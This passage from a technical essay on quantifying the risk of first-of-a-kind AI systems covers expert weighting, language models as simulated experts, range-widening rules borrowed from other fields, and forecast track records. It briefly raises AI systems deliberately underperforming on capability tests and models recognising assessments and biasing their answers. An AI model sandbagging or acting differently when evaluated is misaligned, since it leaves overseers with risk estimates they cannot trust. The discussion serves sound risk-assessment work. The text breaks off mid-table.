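Six of the ten true answers fell outside Omar's 90% ranges, so his ranges are far too narrow. The weighting also depends on informativeness, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on a smaller range of values. Each expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their informativeness score. If Omar scores 3 for informativeness and Ruth scores 1.5, Omar still gets only about 0.4% of the total weight, because accuracy scores differ by factors of hundreds and informativeness scores usually differ by much less. In practice, the assessor would probably set a minimum accuracy score and give him no weight.

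Results from real panels strongly support checking experts' accuracy. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had an accuracy score below 0.05. A calibrated expert would get a score that low only about one time in 20. But 25 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined result in 26 of the 33 studies, while equal weighting did so in only three.

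That comparison somewhat favors performance weighting, because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. When researchers held some questions back, performance weighting still did better than equal weighting, but by a smaller margin. Users of the classical model also produced nearly all of these data.

Assessors have no easy substitute for seed questions. In a few studies, experts ranked each other, and their rankings correlated negatively with performance. One of the earliest studies also found that experts' scores on general knowledge questions did not predict how well they did in their own field.

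Good seed questions are hard to find for a new technology because the field is small and experts may already know the results an assessor would like to use. One option is to ask about results that are due soon. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends registering predictions before uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without AI. It proposes this as a way to check risk models, but the same predictions could also serve as seed questions for the experts.

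However, such questions test only what is observable now. Someone who accurately predicts how much today's AI helps novice hackers may have no special insight into what criminals would do with a system that works for weeks by itself. A good score is therefore a stronger reason to trust an expert on the familiar steps of an attack than on the new ones.

### Averaging distributions and averaging percentiles

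After choosing the weights, the assessor has to combine the answers. Two common methods for this give very different results unless the experts roughly agree.

Suppose two experts estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. One thinks every value from 1% to 5% is equally likely, and the other thinks the same of every value from 30% to 50%. The assessor can average the distributions by giving each expert's distribution half the weight. The assessor can also average the percentiles by taking the midpoint between the experts' 5th percentiles, between their medians, and so on.

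| | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the value is above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1.2% | 3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Second expert | 31% | 40% | 49% | 100% |
| Averaged distributions | 1.4% | 21.5% | 48% | 50% |
| Averaged percentiles | 16.1% | 21.5% | 26.9% | 0% |

Both methods give the same mean. But the averaged percentiles give a 90% range of about 16% to 27%, and both experts consider every value in that range impossible. The averaged distributions still show that the value is either very low or very high. If the assessor had to act on any risk above 30%, averaging the percentiles would hide the second expert's warning.

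Averaging percentiles suits experts who differ only through small random errors, as two thermometers in the same room do. Experts on a first-of-a-kind system more often represent competing views, as do the reference classes for it. In 18 of Cooke's 33 studies, averaged percentiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. The method is still popular because it is easy to calculate and produces a tidy range.

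An average can hide disagreement among experts even when it is the right single estimate. In the malware pilot, the mean estimate for the hardest puzzle was 58%, but three experts said 70% or more and two said 38%. The assessor should report both groups of answers next to the mean and explain why they differ.

Murray and colleagues averaged the distributions. Their simulation repeatedly picked one expert at random and used only their answers for the whole attack. This matters when an attack has several steps. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 50%. Their overall estimates are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. An assessor who averages step by step gets 30% for each step and 9% overall, because this combines one expert's low estimate for one step with the other's high estimate for the next, as if the experts' optimism and pessimism changed randomly from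 step to step.

### Language models standing in for experts

Nine experts took weeks or months on one attack, and Murray and colleagues wanted to model nine attacks using thousands of estimates. They therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for most of the work and had it answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reproduces an earlier version of the prompt, which includes the line "Historically you have been overconfident."

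The researchers could compare the simulated panel with the human one for the ransomware attack on smaller businesses. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

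The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, which is unsurprising because all five came from the same model. Unlike the human panel's, their uncertainty did not grow steadily with the capability of the imagined AI, which is a serious flaw for an assessor interested in novelty. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though the prompt specified that it could do everything the less capable one could.

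Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the central estimate. In two of the nine attack types, the total risk appeared to be lower with the AI of 2025 than without any. The researchers explain this partly by the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly by the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the simulation calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the range without AI is 1 to 20 attacks a year, with 3 the most likely number. The mean is (1 + 12 + 20) / 6 = 5.5. If a simulated expert gives a range of 2 to 6 with AI, with 4 the most likely, the mean is (2 + 16 + 6) / 6 = 4. The mean falls even though the most likely number rises, because the expert left out the chance of a very bad year.

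Jackson and colleagues compare three kinds of estimators, drawing on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They rate human specialists as the most valid source but a scarce one, and people who know both AI and the field in question are rarer still. Superforecasters may match specialists on some questions, but it is still unclear whether they can judge, for example, how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

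Jackson and colleagues accept that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible answers, but point out that nobody has calibrated them against real outcomes. Agreement with a human panel is not enough to validate them, since human panels disagree among themselves. Using language models to estimate the risk of language models is also circular. As models get better at recognising when they are part of an assessment, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. Jackson and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favour situations that are common in their training data, and a first-of-a-kind system would not be one of these.

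For now, simulated experts seem most useful for choosing which factors a human panel should assess, but they are a poor basis for deciding how uncertain to be.

### Adjusting the answers for novelty

None of these protocols includes a specific allowance for a system being new. An assessor can add such an allowance in four ways, some of which have been tried more than others.

The most developed approach is to estimate the familiar and new parts of the risk separately. Murray and colleagues did this by asking the panel only how AI would change the figures from past attacks. They have not yet compared the results with actual losses, and they chose mostly attacks that were already common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that this choice could leave out new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. It argues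 that such attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but this argument is much weaker for a longer period.

An assessor can also add a branch for the possibility that none of the panel's models is right, with its own probability and a much wider range of outcomes. Risk modellers can already do part of this with a "leak" term, which covers routes to the harm that the model leaves out. In the December 2025 method, the researchers set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not included every route. An assessor who did the same for OpenAI's agents would have given no probability to an attack organised through an improvised message board.

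Experts will find it hard to estimate the size of this branch because they can't picture what it contains. It may help to ask them about specific ways the whole model could fail. For example, the tests may have understated what the AI can do because the testers made too little effort or the AI deliberately underperformed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if the model included it, since it would make all the estimates too low at once. Jackson and colleagues recommend maintaining several risk models with different structures and comparing their results. That helps when one of the models is roughly right, but experts still need a separate branch for the case in which all of them are wrong.

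The third way is to ask experts for estimates conditional on different reference classes. The assessor asks what the risk would be if the system behaved like ordinary software, what it would be if the system behaved like a skilled human attacker, and how likely each case is. The AI studies have used conditional questions for levels of ability but not for reference classes, so this remains a proposal.

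Suppose all the experts in the malware pilot had accepted that the chance of success is 72% if the puzzles represent real malware work and 38% if they don't. An expert who thought there was a 75% chance that they do would estimate 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 38%, or about 64%. One who put that chance at 25% would estimate about 47%. The panel would still disagree, but only about whether the puzzles represent real malware work, which researchers could investigate, for example with an uplift study.

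Finally, the assessor can widen the experts' ranges afterwards, based on how far similar estimates have missed. This is the easiest adjustment because it needs no new estimates from the panel, but none of the AI elicitation studies has tested it. It may also count the same uncertainty twice, since experts in the ransomware study had already widened their own ranges for abilities that no AI had yet shown. The assessor should ask panel members whether their ranges allow for the system being new, and record the original ranges before changing them.

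## How much to widen, judged by past errors

It is better to widen a panel's ranges by about as much as earlier estimates of new things missed. Doubling every range is easy but hard to defend. The FAA's method for new rockets already uses past results, because it starts from how often similar rockets failed on their first flights. Converting an expert's 70% range to a 90% range does not account for past errors, because it takes the expert's stated confidence as given.

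Several older fields have kept records of their errors. Cost estimates for unusual projects have mostly been too low, so new estimates of this kind should be shifted upward. Physicists have overestimated some quantities and underestimated others by more than their stated uncertainties, which calls for wider uncertainty ranges rather than a shift in one direction.

### Uplifts for unusual public projects

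HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, tells officials to increase their estimates of a public project's cost and duration. Its document *Optimism Bias* bases the increases on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past overruns. The document sets larger increases for "non-standard" building and civil engineering projects, meaning those that are innovative, mostly unique or especially complex.

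| Type of project | Increase in capital cost | Increase in duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard building | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard building | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 54% |

Although the guidance calls these values "upper bounds", they are averages of past overruns, not worst cases. The increase therefore shifts the estimate without widening the range around it. If officials estimate that a specialist hospital will cost £100 million, they start from £151 million, because such projects have overrun by about 51% on average. Some will cost more. The widening comes from the sensitivity tests that HM Treasury asks for around the adjusted figure, which show the range of possible outcomes.

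Officials can use a smaller increase if they have dealt with known causes of overruns, such as an inexperienced contractor or a poor site survey. In the guidance's example, the hospital's planners have dealt with causes that account for about 24% of the usual overrun, so the increase falls from 51% to 39% and the estimate falls to £139 million. But the planners need clear evidence that they have managed each cause, and someone independent should verify it before they apply the reduction. An AI developer who wants a smaller allowance because of a new safeguard could reasonably face the same rule.

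According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, the percentages are for use when officials lack more robust data of their own. Homes England, the government's housing agency, lets a reference-class forecast replace them if the forecast can be shown to be accurate. Such a forecast gives a range of past outcomes as well as an average, so it can supply both the shift and the widening.

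### Pioneer plants

The Treasury's table has only two levels of novelty for a building. The American research organisation RAND produced a much finer measure. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants, most of which were the first to use some new chemical or energy process. They had 106 usable cost estimates, made at different stages, for 40 of the plants. They removed the effects of inflation and of changes in what the plant was meant to produce, then divided each estimate by the final cost.

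| Stage of the estimate | Range that engineers usually assumed | Actual average | Actual range (one standard deviation) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (research and development) | 60% to 140% | 49% | 27% to 72% | 7 |
| 1 | 70% to 130% | 62% | 40% to 85% | 18 |
| 2 | 80% to 120% | 78% | 63% to 92% | 30 |
| 3 | 90% to 110% | 83% | 71% to 95% | 27 |
| 4 (engineering complete) | 95% to 105% | 93% | 85% to 101% | 24 |

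On average, the earliest estimates were less than half of the final cost. Suppose a company estimates at that stage that its plant will cost $100 million. Under the usual assumption, the final cost would be between about $71 million and $167 million. Judging by the record, it would be about $204 million ($100 million / 0.49), with a range from $139 million to $370 million. The central estimate has to double, and the range has to become more than twice as wide. Widening the range without moving its centre would have put much of it below $100 million, where final costs hardly ever fell.

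The first row rests on only seven estimates. The sample also includes only finished plants, not projects that companies abandoned when costs rose, so the true errors were probably larger.

Merrow and colleagues found that inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which companies often blamed for such overruns, accounted for only about a quarter of the shortfall. Most of the rest depended on things a company could have known early, above all how much of the plant was new and how well engineers had defined the project. An earlier RAND review, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), also named technological innovation as one of the main causes of error in every type of system it examined.

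The 1981 study turned this into a formula that predicts the ratio of estimated to actual cost. Each 10% of the estimated cost that goes to commercially unproven technology lowers the ratio by about 3 percentage points. Poor project definition lowers it further, especially when the process is still in development. The results below apply the formula to three hypothetical plants that are otherwise alike, with middling values for complexity, project definition and so on.

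| Plant | Predicted ratio | Likely cost if the estimate is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only proven technology | 0.89 | $112 million |
| 60% of the cost in unproven technology | 0.71 | $140 million |
| The same, with the process still in development | 0.62 | $162 million |

Across all 106 estimates, the ratios had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Once the formula took account of what was new and how well defined each project was, the typical remaining error was about 8 points. With an inventory of novel features, the companies could tell which estimates were likely to be far too low, so they could replace much of the widening with an upward shift in those estimates. The 8-point figure is somewhat too low, since the researchers fitted the formula to the same estimates they tested it on.

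### Contingency for untested processes

Cost engineers use a simpler scale when they have no such formula. The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's guide to estimating power plant costs (NETL, 2021) reproduces a table from AACE, an association of cost engineers. Engineers use the table to add a "process contingency" to each section of a plant, depending on how developed that section's technology is.

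| State of the technology | Amount added to that section's cost |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | 0% to 10% |
| Full-sized modules have operated | 5% to 20% |
| Data from a small pilot plant | 20% to 35% |
| Data from laboratory-scale tests | 30% to 70% |
| New concept with limited data | 40% or more |

The contingency shifts the estimate, because NETL adds it for costs that experience has shown to be likely but nobody can itemise yet. The accuracy range is separate, and for an early concept study it runs from 25% below the estimate to 50% above it.

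Suppose a plant has an $80 million section in commercial use and a $20 million section tested only in the laboratory. A 5% contingency on the first adds $4 million and a 50% contingency on the second adds $10 million, which raises the estimate to $114 million. Leaving aside the plant's other contingencies, the accuracy range then runs from about $86 million to $171 million. An assessor who has split an AI risk into familiar and new steps can likewise add more uncertainty to the new steps than to the familiar ones.

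The table's percentages may be too low for the newest technologies. The earliest estimates in the RAND study would have needed an increase of about 100% for the whole plant, and companies already commonly include larger contingencies in estimates for pioneer plants. The last row has no upper limit, which avoids false precision but leaves the estimator to choose a number where guidance would help most.

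### Tenfold factors for chemicals

Toxicologists use much larger factors, because they often have to set a safe dose for people from animal tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from a dose that caused no observed harm in the test animals and divides it by a factor, 10 by default, for each gap in the evidence. One factor allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than most. The agency can add others if the study was short or if even the lowest dose tested did some harm.

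A further factor covers missing data. The agency often divides by 3 if a chemical lacks either a study of its effects on fetal development or a study of its effects on reproduction over two generations, and by 10 if it lacks both. The 3 is a rounded √10, so two factors of 3 together count as 10.

Suppose animals tolerated 30 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day, and one of those two studies is missing. The total factor is 10 × 10 × 3 = 300, so the safe daily dose for people is 30 / 300 = 0.1 mg per kilogram. The factors set a limit far enough below the estimated harmful dose to be safe in most cases. This makes them closer to a safety margin than to a change in the best estimate or a range around it. A dose of 0.2 mg per kilogram is over the limit, but that doesn't mean toxicologists expect it to cause harm.

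In a 2002 review of its methods, the EPA recommended a cap of 3,000 on the product. It also advised against setting a safe dose if the evidence has four or more gaps that each need the full factor of 10. One reason for a cap is that multiplying cautious factors gives a result more cautious than any of them. Suppose each of four independent factors has a true value that is typically about 3, with a 5% chance of exceeding 10. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1,000, but multiplying four factors of 10 gives 10,000. The other reason is that someone who needs four such factors knows too little for the answer to mean much.

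Toxicologists adopted the tenfold factors as round numbers and compared them with data later, so an AI assessor has no reason to copy the 10. Their rule about when to stop estimating is more useful. If an estimate needs large allowances for most of its steps, the assessor should report that the evidence doesn't support a number and recommend tests that would fill the gaps.

### Overconfidence about physical constants

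Physicists can check their past uncertainty estimates unusually well because they keep measuring the same quantities with better instruments. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared old values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones, and examined how often the later value fell outside the range that the old uncertainty implied.

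The calculation is simple. The assessor subtracts the old value from the new one and divides by the old standard error, which gives

x = (new value − old value) / old standard error.

Shlyakhter's *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994) gives the mass of the electron as an example. The recommended value in 1961 was 0.510976 MeV, with an uncertainty of 0.000007. By 1990 it was 0.510999, a difference of 3.3 times the old uncertainty. If errors followed the bell curve that physicists usually assume, a miss that large would happen about once in a thousand cases.

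This case fits a general pattern. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces Henrion and Fischhoff's chart of light-speed measurements from 1875 to 1958, and describes such histories as a zigzag towards the current value. Averaging many readings reduces random error, but not the error from a flaw in the instrument or theory that affects every reading the same way. Physicists also cannot include a flaw they don't suspect in their stated uncertainty.

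Shlyakhter compared 340 pairs of old and new values from three areas of nuclear and particle physics. The new value should have differed from the old one by more than two standard errors about 5% of the time, but it did so in 15% to 30% of cases. About 5% of the new values differed by more than four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share that a bell curve predicts.

A similar pattern appeared outside basic research, in about 200 pairs of uranium measurements from the soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio, where lawyers had asked for repeat measurements. Forecasts did worse: Shlyakhter found that the official ranges were far too narrow both in the United Nations' 1973 projections of each country's population in 1985 and in American government projections of energy use in 1990. Energy projections made in 1987 had smaller errors than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also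 narrower, so the forecasters were about as overconfident three years ahead as seven.

### A rule for inflating ranges

Shlyakhter's explanation is that people misjudge their own accuracy by varying amounts. Some estimates are nearly as accurate as the people who made them believe, and others are several times worse, so doubling every range would not correct them all. Let t be the ratio of the true standard error to the stated one. He assumes that t follows the upper half of a bell curve that peaks at 1, so t is never below 1 and larger values are rarer. A single number, u, sets the width of the curve. When u is 0, stated uncertainties are correct. When u is 1, the true standard error averages 1.8 times the stated one, and when u is 3, it averages 3.4 times.

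Mixing good and bad estimates in this way gives far more large misses than one bell curve does. For u of at least 1 and x of about 3 or more, the chance that the true value is more than x stated standard errors away is roughly

exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

To use the rule, an assessor first finds past estimates that had stated uncertainties and whose true values are now known. The assessor then calculates x for each, finds the u that fits the results, and uses that u to stretch the new range. The table gives the stretch for a 90% range and the share of such ranges that would miss the true value before stretching. I derive that share from the full curve.

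| u | Data it fits | Share of stated 90% ranges that miss | Stretch for a 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfectly calibrated estimates | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | Physical and environmental measurements | 33% | about 1.8 |
| 3 | Population and energy projections | 54% | about 3.8 |

Suppose a panel expects 400 successful attacks next year, with a 90% range from 200 to 800. The assessor works with logarithms, as Shlyakhter does for quantities that can't be negative. The range extends by a factor of 2 in each direction, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. Under a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, so one standard error is 0.693 / 1.645, or 0.42.

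With u = 3, the assessor needs the x at which only 10% of true values lie further away:

exp(−x / 2.7) = 0.10, so x = 2.7 × 2.303, or about 6.2.

The new range extends 6.2 × 0.42, or about 2.6, in each direction on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of nearly 14 either way, so the range runs from about 29 to 5,500 attacks. With u = 1 it would run from about 110 to 1,400. The central value is 400 in both cases, so only the width changes.

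Shlyakhter applied the rule to the cancer risk of children who swallow soil containing benzene. With his inputs and no inflation, the 95th percentile of the added lifetime risk is about 1.4 in a billion. With u = 1, it rises to about 9 in a billion. Multiplying the cautious values of all the inputs gives almost the same answer. He calls that a coincidence and warns that in other cases this shortcut may not be cautious enough.

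The rule tends to widen ranges too little because it leaves out every case in which the old estimate missed by ten or more standard errors, assuming that someone must have made a major mistake. For the population projections, that left 114 of 164 countries. But an assessor of a new system needs to allow for major mistakes too. *Not Normal* (2016), a broader study of repeated scientific measurements, found that the differences often come close to a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. A 99% range is five times as wide as a 95% range for a Cauchy distribution, but only 1.3 times as wide for a bell curve. A widening factor that works for 90% ranges may therefore be far too small for rare extremes.

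The rule also assumes that past estimates were as likely to be too high as too low. If every past forecast were about four standard errors too low, the rule would produce a large u and an enormous range, even though raising the forecasts by four standard errors would have fixed most of the problem. An assessor should first remove the average error, then calculate u from the errors that remain.

Finally, the record of past errors has to be relevant to the new case. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* notes that methods of this kind assume future errors will resemble past ones. Shlyakhter concedes that old misunderstandings can't prevent a new one in a very different situation. He recommends taking u from the most similar data available and applying it only after a standard analysis, so that readers can see the factor and undo it.

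### The record of AI forecasts

The closest track record for someone assessing AI risk is that of people who forecast AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic and existential risks, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Some of the questions were about AI progress and can now be checked against what happened. The institute later reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025.

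A single event with a probability of 8.6% doesn't prove bad forecasting, but later forecasts mostly missed in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median answers with the best scores models achieved. The last row of the table comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scores his own forecast along with other people's.

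| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |

The survey's forecasters did fairly well. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on a test of fixing software. Their largest error was on Cybench, the puzzle set from the malware pilot. This error is a problem because cybersecurity risk estimates depend on Cybench.

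Todd's figure, published in March 2025, was what the trend would imply for the end of 2026 if it continued. He was already more optimistic about the pace of AI than most, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Even so, his figure for FrontierMath was off by 62 percentage points with three months to go. The survey forecast the same test only one year ahead. Comparing the two errors suggests that errors grow quickly as forecasts look further ahead, although one test can't establish how quickly.

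Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

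So the direction of the shift depends on who made the forecast. An assessor should probably move a superforecaster's date earlier and a company chief executive's date somewhat later.

The size of the shift is much harder to determine. The three survey results in the table were too low by 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 11, but three tests are weak evidence about a fourth. They also aren't independent, since the same advance in models can raise every score at once. Nor can the average be added to every forecast, since adding 11 points to 95% gives more than 100%. A median published without a range can show that forecasters were too low, but it doesn't help estimate u because it can't show whether they judged their own uncertainty correctly.

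The record also covers 18 months of rapid progress. If progress slowed, a correction fitted to that period would make forecasts too high. This is a reason to widen the range as well as shift it, and to refit the correction whenever new results arrive.

### Errors about capabilities and errors about harms

Almost all of these scored forecasts concern what AI can do or how much money it earns, and very few concern harm. Most of the outcomes the 2022 tournament was designed around, such as extinction, either can't be scored yet or would leave no one to score them. Smaller harms could be scored if incident databases recorded AI's part in them more often. A surprise such as the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to expect more surprises, but it doesn't show how far off harm estimates usually are.

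Forecasters underestimated capabilities, but they may not have underestimated harms by a similar factor. Harm also depends on misuse and defences, and defenders can use the same model. A forecaster could underestimate capabilities while overestimating the likelihood of the other steps that lead to harm.

A small calculation shows how to keep the two apart. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will acquire some dangerous skill within a year. The chance of a serious incident is 5% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is

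0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%.

Suppose the record of similar forecasts justifies raising the probability of the skill from 20% to 40%. The risk then rises by less than half, to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%. An assessor who doubled the final answer instead would get 3.6%, but would be applying evidence about capabilities to the 5% and the 1%, which it doesn't concern. Those two figures may need wider ranges because no one has tested them, but the forecasting record doesn't justify moving them up or down.

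The malware pilot collected a separate estimate for each level of AI ability, so if AI progressed faster, the assessor would move to the estimates for more capable models sooner. Those estimates could still be too high or too low.

### Borrowing the method without the numbers

The 51% for an unusual building describes British construction costs, and a u of 3 describes how badly demographers and energy analysts judged their own uncertainty decades ago. Neither has any known connection to the size of the error in an estimate of AI misuse, and using a precise factor from another field can make a guess look as if it were based on measurement.

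An AI assessor can adopt these fields' method of setting factors. The allowance should be largest for the steps where the inventory lists something new, as it is for the untested section of a power plant. A developer should start from the full average error and give evidence for any reduction.

Until AI has its own record of past errors, assessors can use Shlyakhter's values to test whether a decision depends on how much uncertainty they add. A measured test score resembles a laboratory measurement, so u = 1 is a reasonable value to try. A forecast of how many criminals will use a system in two years is more like a population projection, which suggests a u of at least 3. If the decision is the same with no inflation, with u = 1 and with u = 3, the exact factor doesn't matter much. If the decision changes, the assessor should show the results side by side and say that no AI data exist to choose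 between them.

Building that record mostly means writing down forecasts with ranges and checking them. Even a short record can reveal severe overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster would miss at least five out of ten 90% ranges only about once in 600 attempts. But after five misses in ten, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%, which is consistent with both u = 1 and u = 3. About 50 independent ranges would usually distinguish the two. A developer could have that many within a year or two if it asks its panel for a few dozen checkable predictions before each release, such as how many users will try to get round a new filter in the first month.

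## What widening does to the result and to the decision

Suppose an assessor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new agent causes a serious incident at any one customer, which is a tenth of the developer's limit of 1 in 1,000. Because nobody has deployed such an agent before, the assessor widens the range around the estimate but leaves the central value unchanged. If the new range is wide enough, the risk exceeds the limit.

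### Why a wider range can raise the mean

Assessors usually express ranges for small probabilities as factors. For example, "ten times either way" around 1 in 10,000 gives a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, the risk is lognormal and 1 in 10,000 is the median, so the true risk is equally likely to be above or below it. But the chance of an incident is the mean of the possible risks, which is why the insurer who thought the claim rate was either 2% or 10% had to use 6%.

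The mean is higher than the median because the range extends further above the median than below it. Suppose the median risk is 1 in 10,000 (0.0001), and the true risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The higher value is 0.0009 above the median, while the lower one is only 0.00009 below it. The mean is about 0.0005, or five times the median.

For a lognormal risk whose 90% range extends by a factor of F each way,

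mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(F) / 1.645.

| Factor each way | Mean | 95th percentile | Is the mean below 1 in 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uncertainty) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00013 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.00027 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.00085 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.01 | No |

For a factor of 100, the formula gives a mean of 0.005, but a lognormal curve includes impossible probabilities above 1. Counting these as 1 lowers the mean to 0.004. The mean crosses the limit at a factor of about 34.

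Widening doesn't always raise the mean. If an assessor changes a range of 4% to 6% into one of 2% to 8%, and both are symmetrical around 5%, the mean stays at 5%. An assessor can also hold the mean of a lognormal risk fixed, in which case the median has to fall. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper, compare the options for a part with an estimated 50 failures per million hours and a factor of 9 each way:

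| What the 50 stands for | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 50 | 20 | 184 |
| The median | 122 | 50 | 450 |
| The most likely value | 727 | 298 | 2,680 |

Widening the same estimate by the same factor gives means that differ almost fifteenfold, depending on whether the analyst holds the mean or the median fixed. In a hypothetical comparison of two spacecraft designs, this choice determines which design looks safer. Britton and colleagues write that aerospace analysts typically hold the mean fixed, often without a strong reason, and they recommend holding the median fixed instead.

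When assessors hold the mean fixed, widening the range far enough can lower the 95th percentile. In this example, the percentile rises to about 193 at a factor of 15 and then falls. At a factor of 100 it is 99, lower than at a factor of 3. A developer could therefore make a part look safer on this measure by claiming to know less about it. Assessors should ask experts whether their best guess is a mean, a median or a most likely value, and say which one they held fixed when they widened the range.

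### When the argument itself may be wrong

A widened range still assumes that the calculation behind it is basically sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument for it is correct. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

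Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. The assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined the calculation and got one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000.

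This arithmetic applies to the separate branch that an assessor can add in case all the experts' models are wrong. Both inputs are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of a flaw on retractions of medical papers, as a starting point. A statistical model they cite suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

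An assessor can also split the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.999, or 1.2%. The model is often the least reliable of the three. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, physicists understood the theory but left one lithium reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

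The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety analysis for a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the observation selection effect. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after the collider had run for five years.

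The risk if the argument fails is even harder to estimate. A natural starting point is the estimate the assessor would have made without the argument, perhaps from reference classes. For a first-of-a-kind AI system, that estimate could easily be more than 1%.

When the calculated risk is one in a million, almost any other value is higher, so a flaw in the calculation probably means the true risk is higher. Critics object that a flaw could just as well make the true risk lower, and that is right for moderate risks. If the calculated risk were 10%, the same correction would lower it slightly, to 9.99%.

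A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the total risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about 1.01 in a million. But two arguments about an AI model might rely on the same capability test. If there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that a flaw in the test undermines both, the total risk is about three in a million.

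### Rules for comparing a wide estimate with a limit

The assessor still has to decide whether a wide estimate meets the limit. Here are four rules for deciding, applied to two estimates with a limit of 1 in 1,000. Estimate A is lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. In estimate B, the risk is 1 in a million if the safety argument holds and 10% if it fails, and the chance that it fails is 2%.

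| Rule | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must be below the limit | 0.0005, meets it | 0.002, breaks it |
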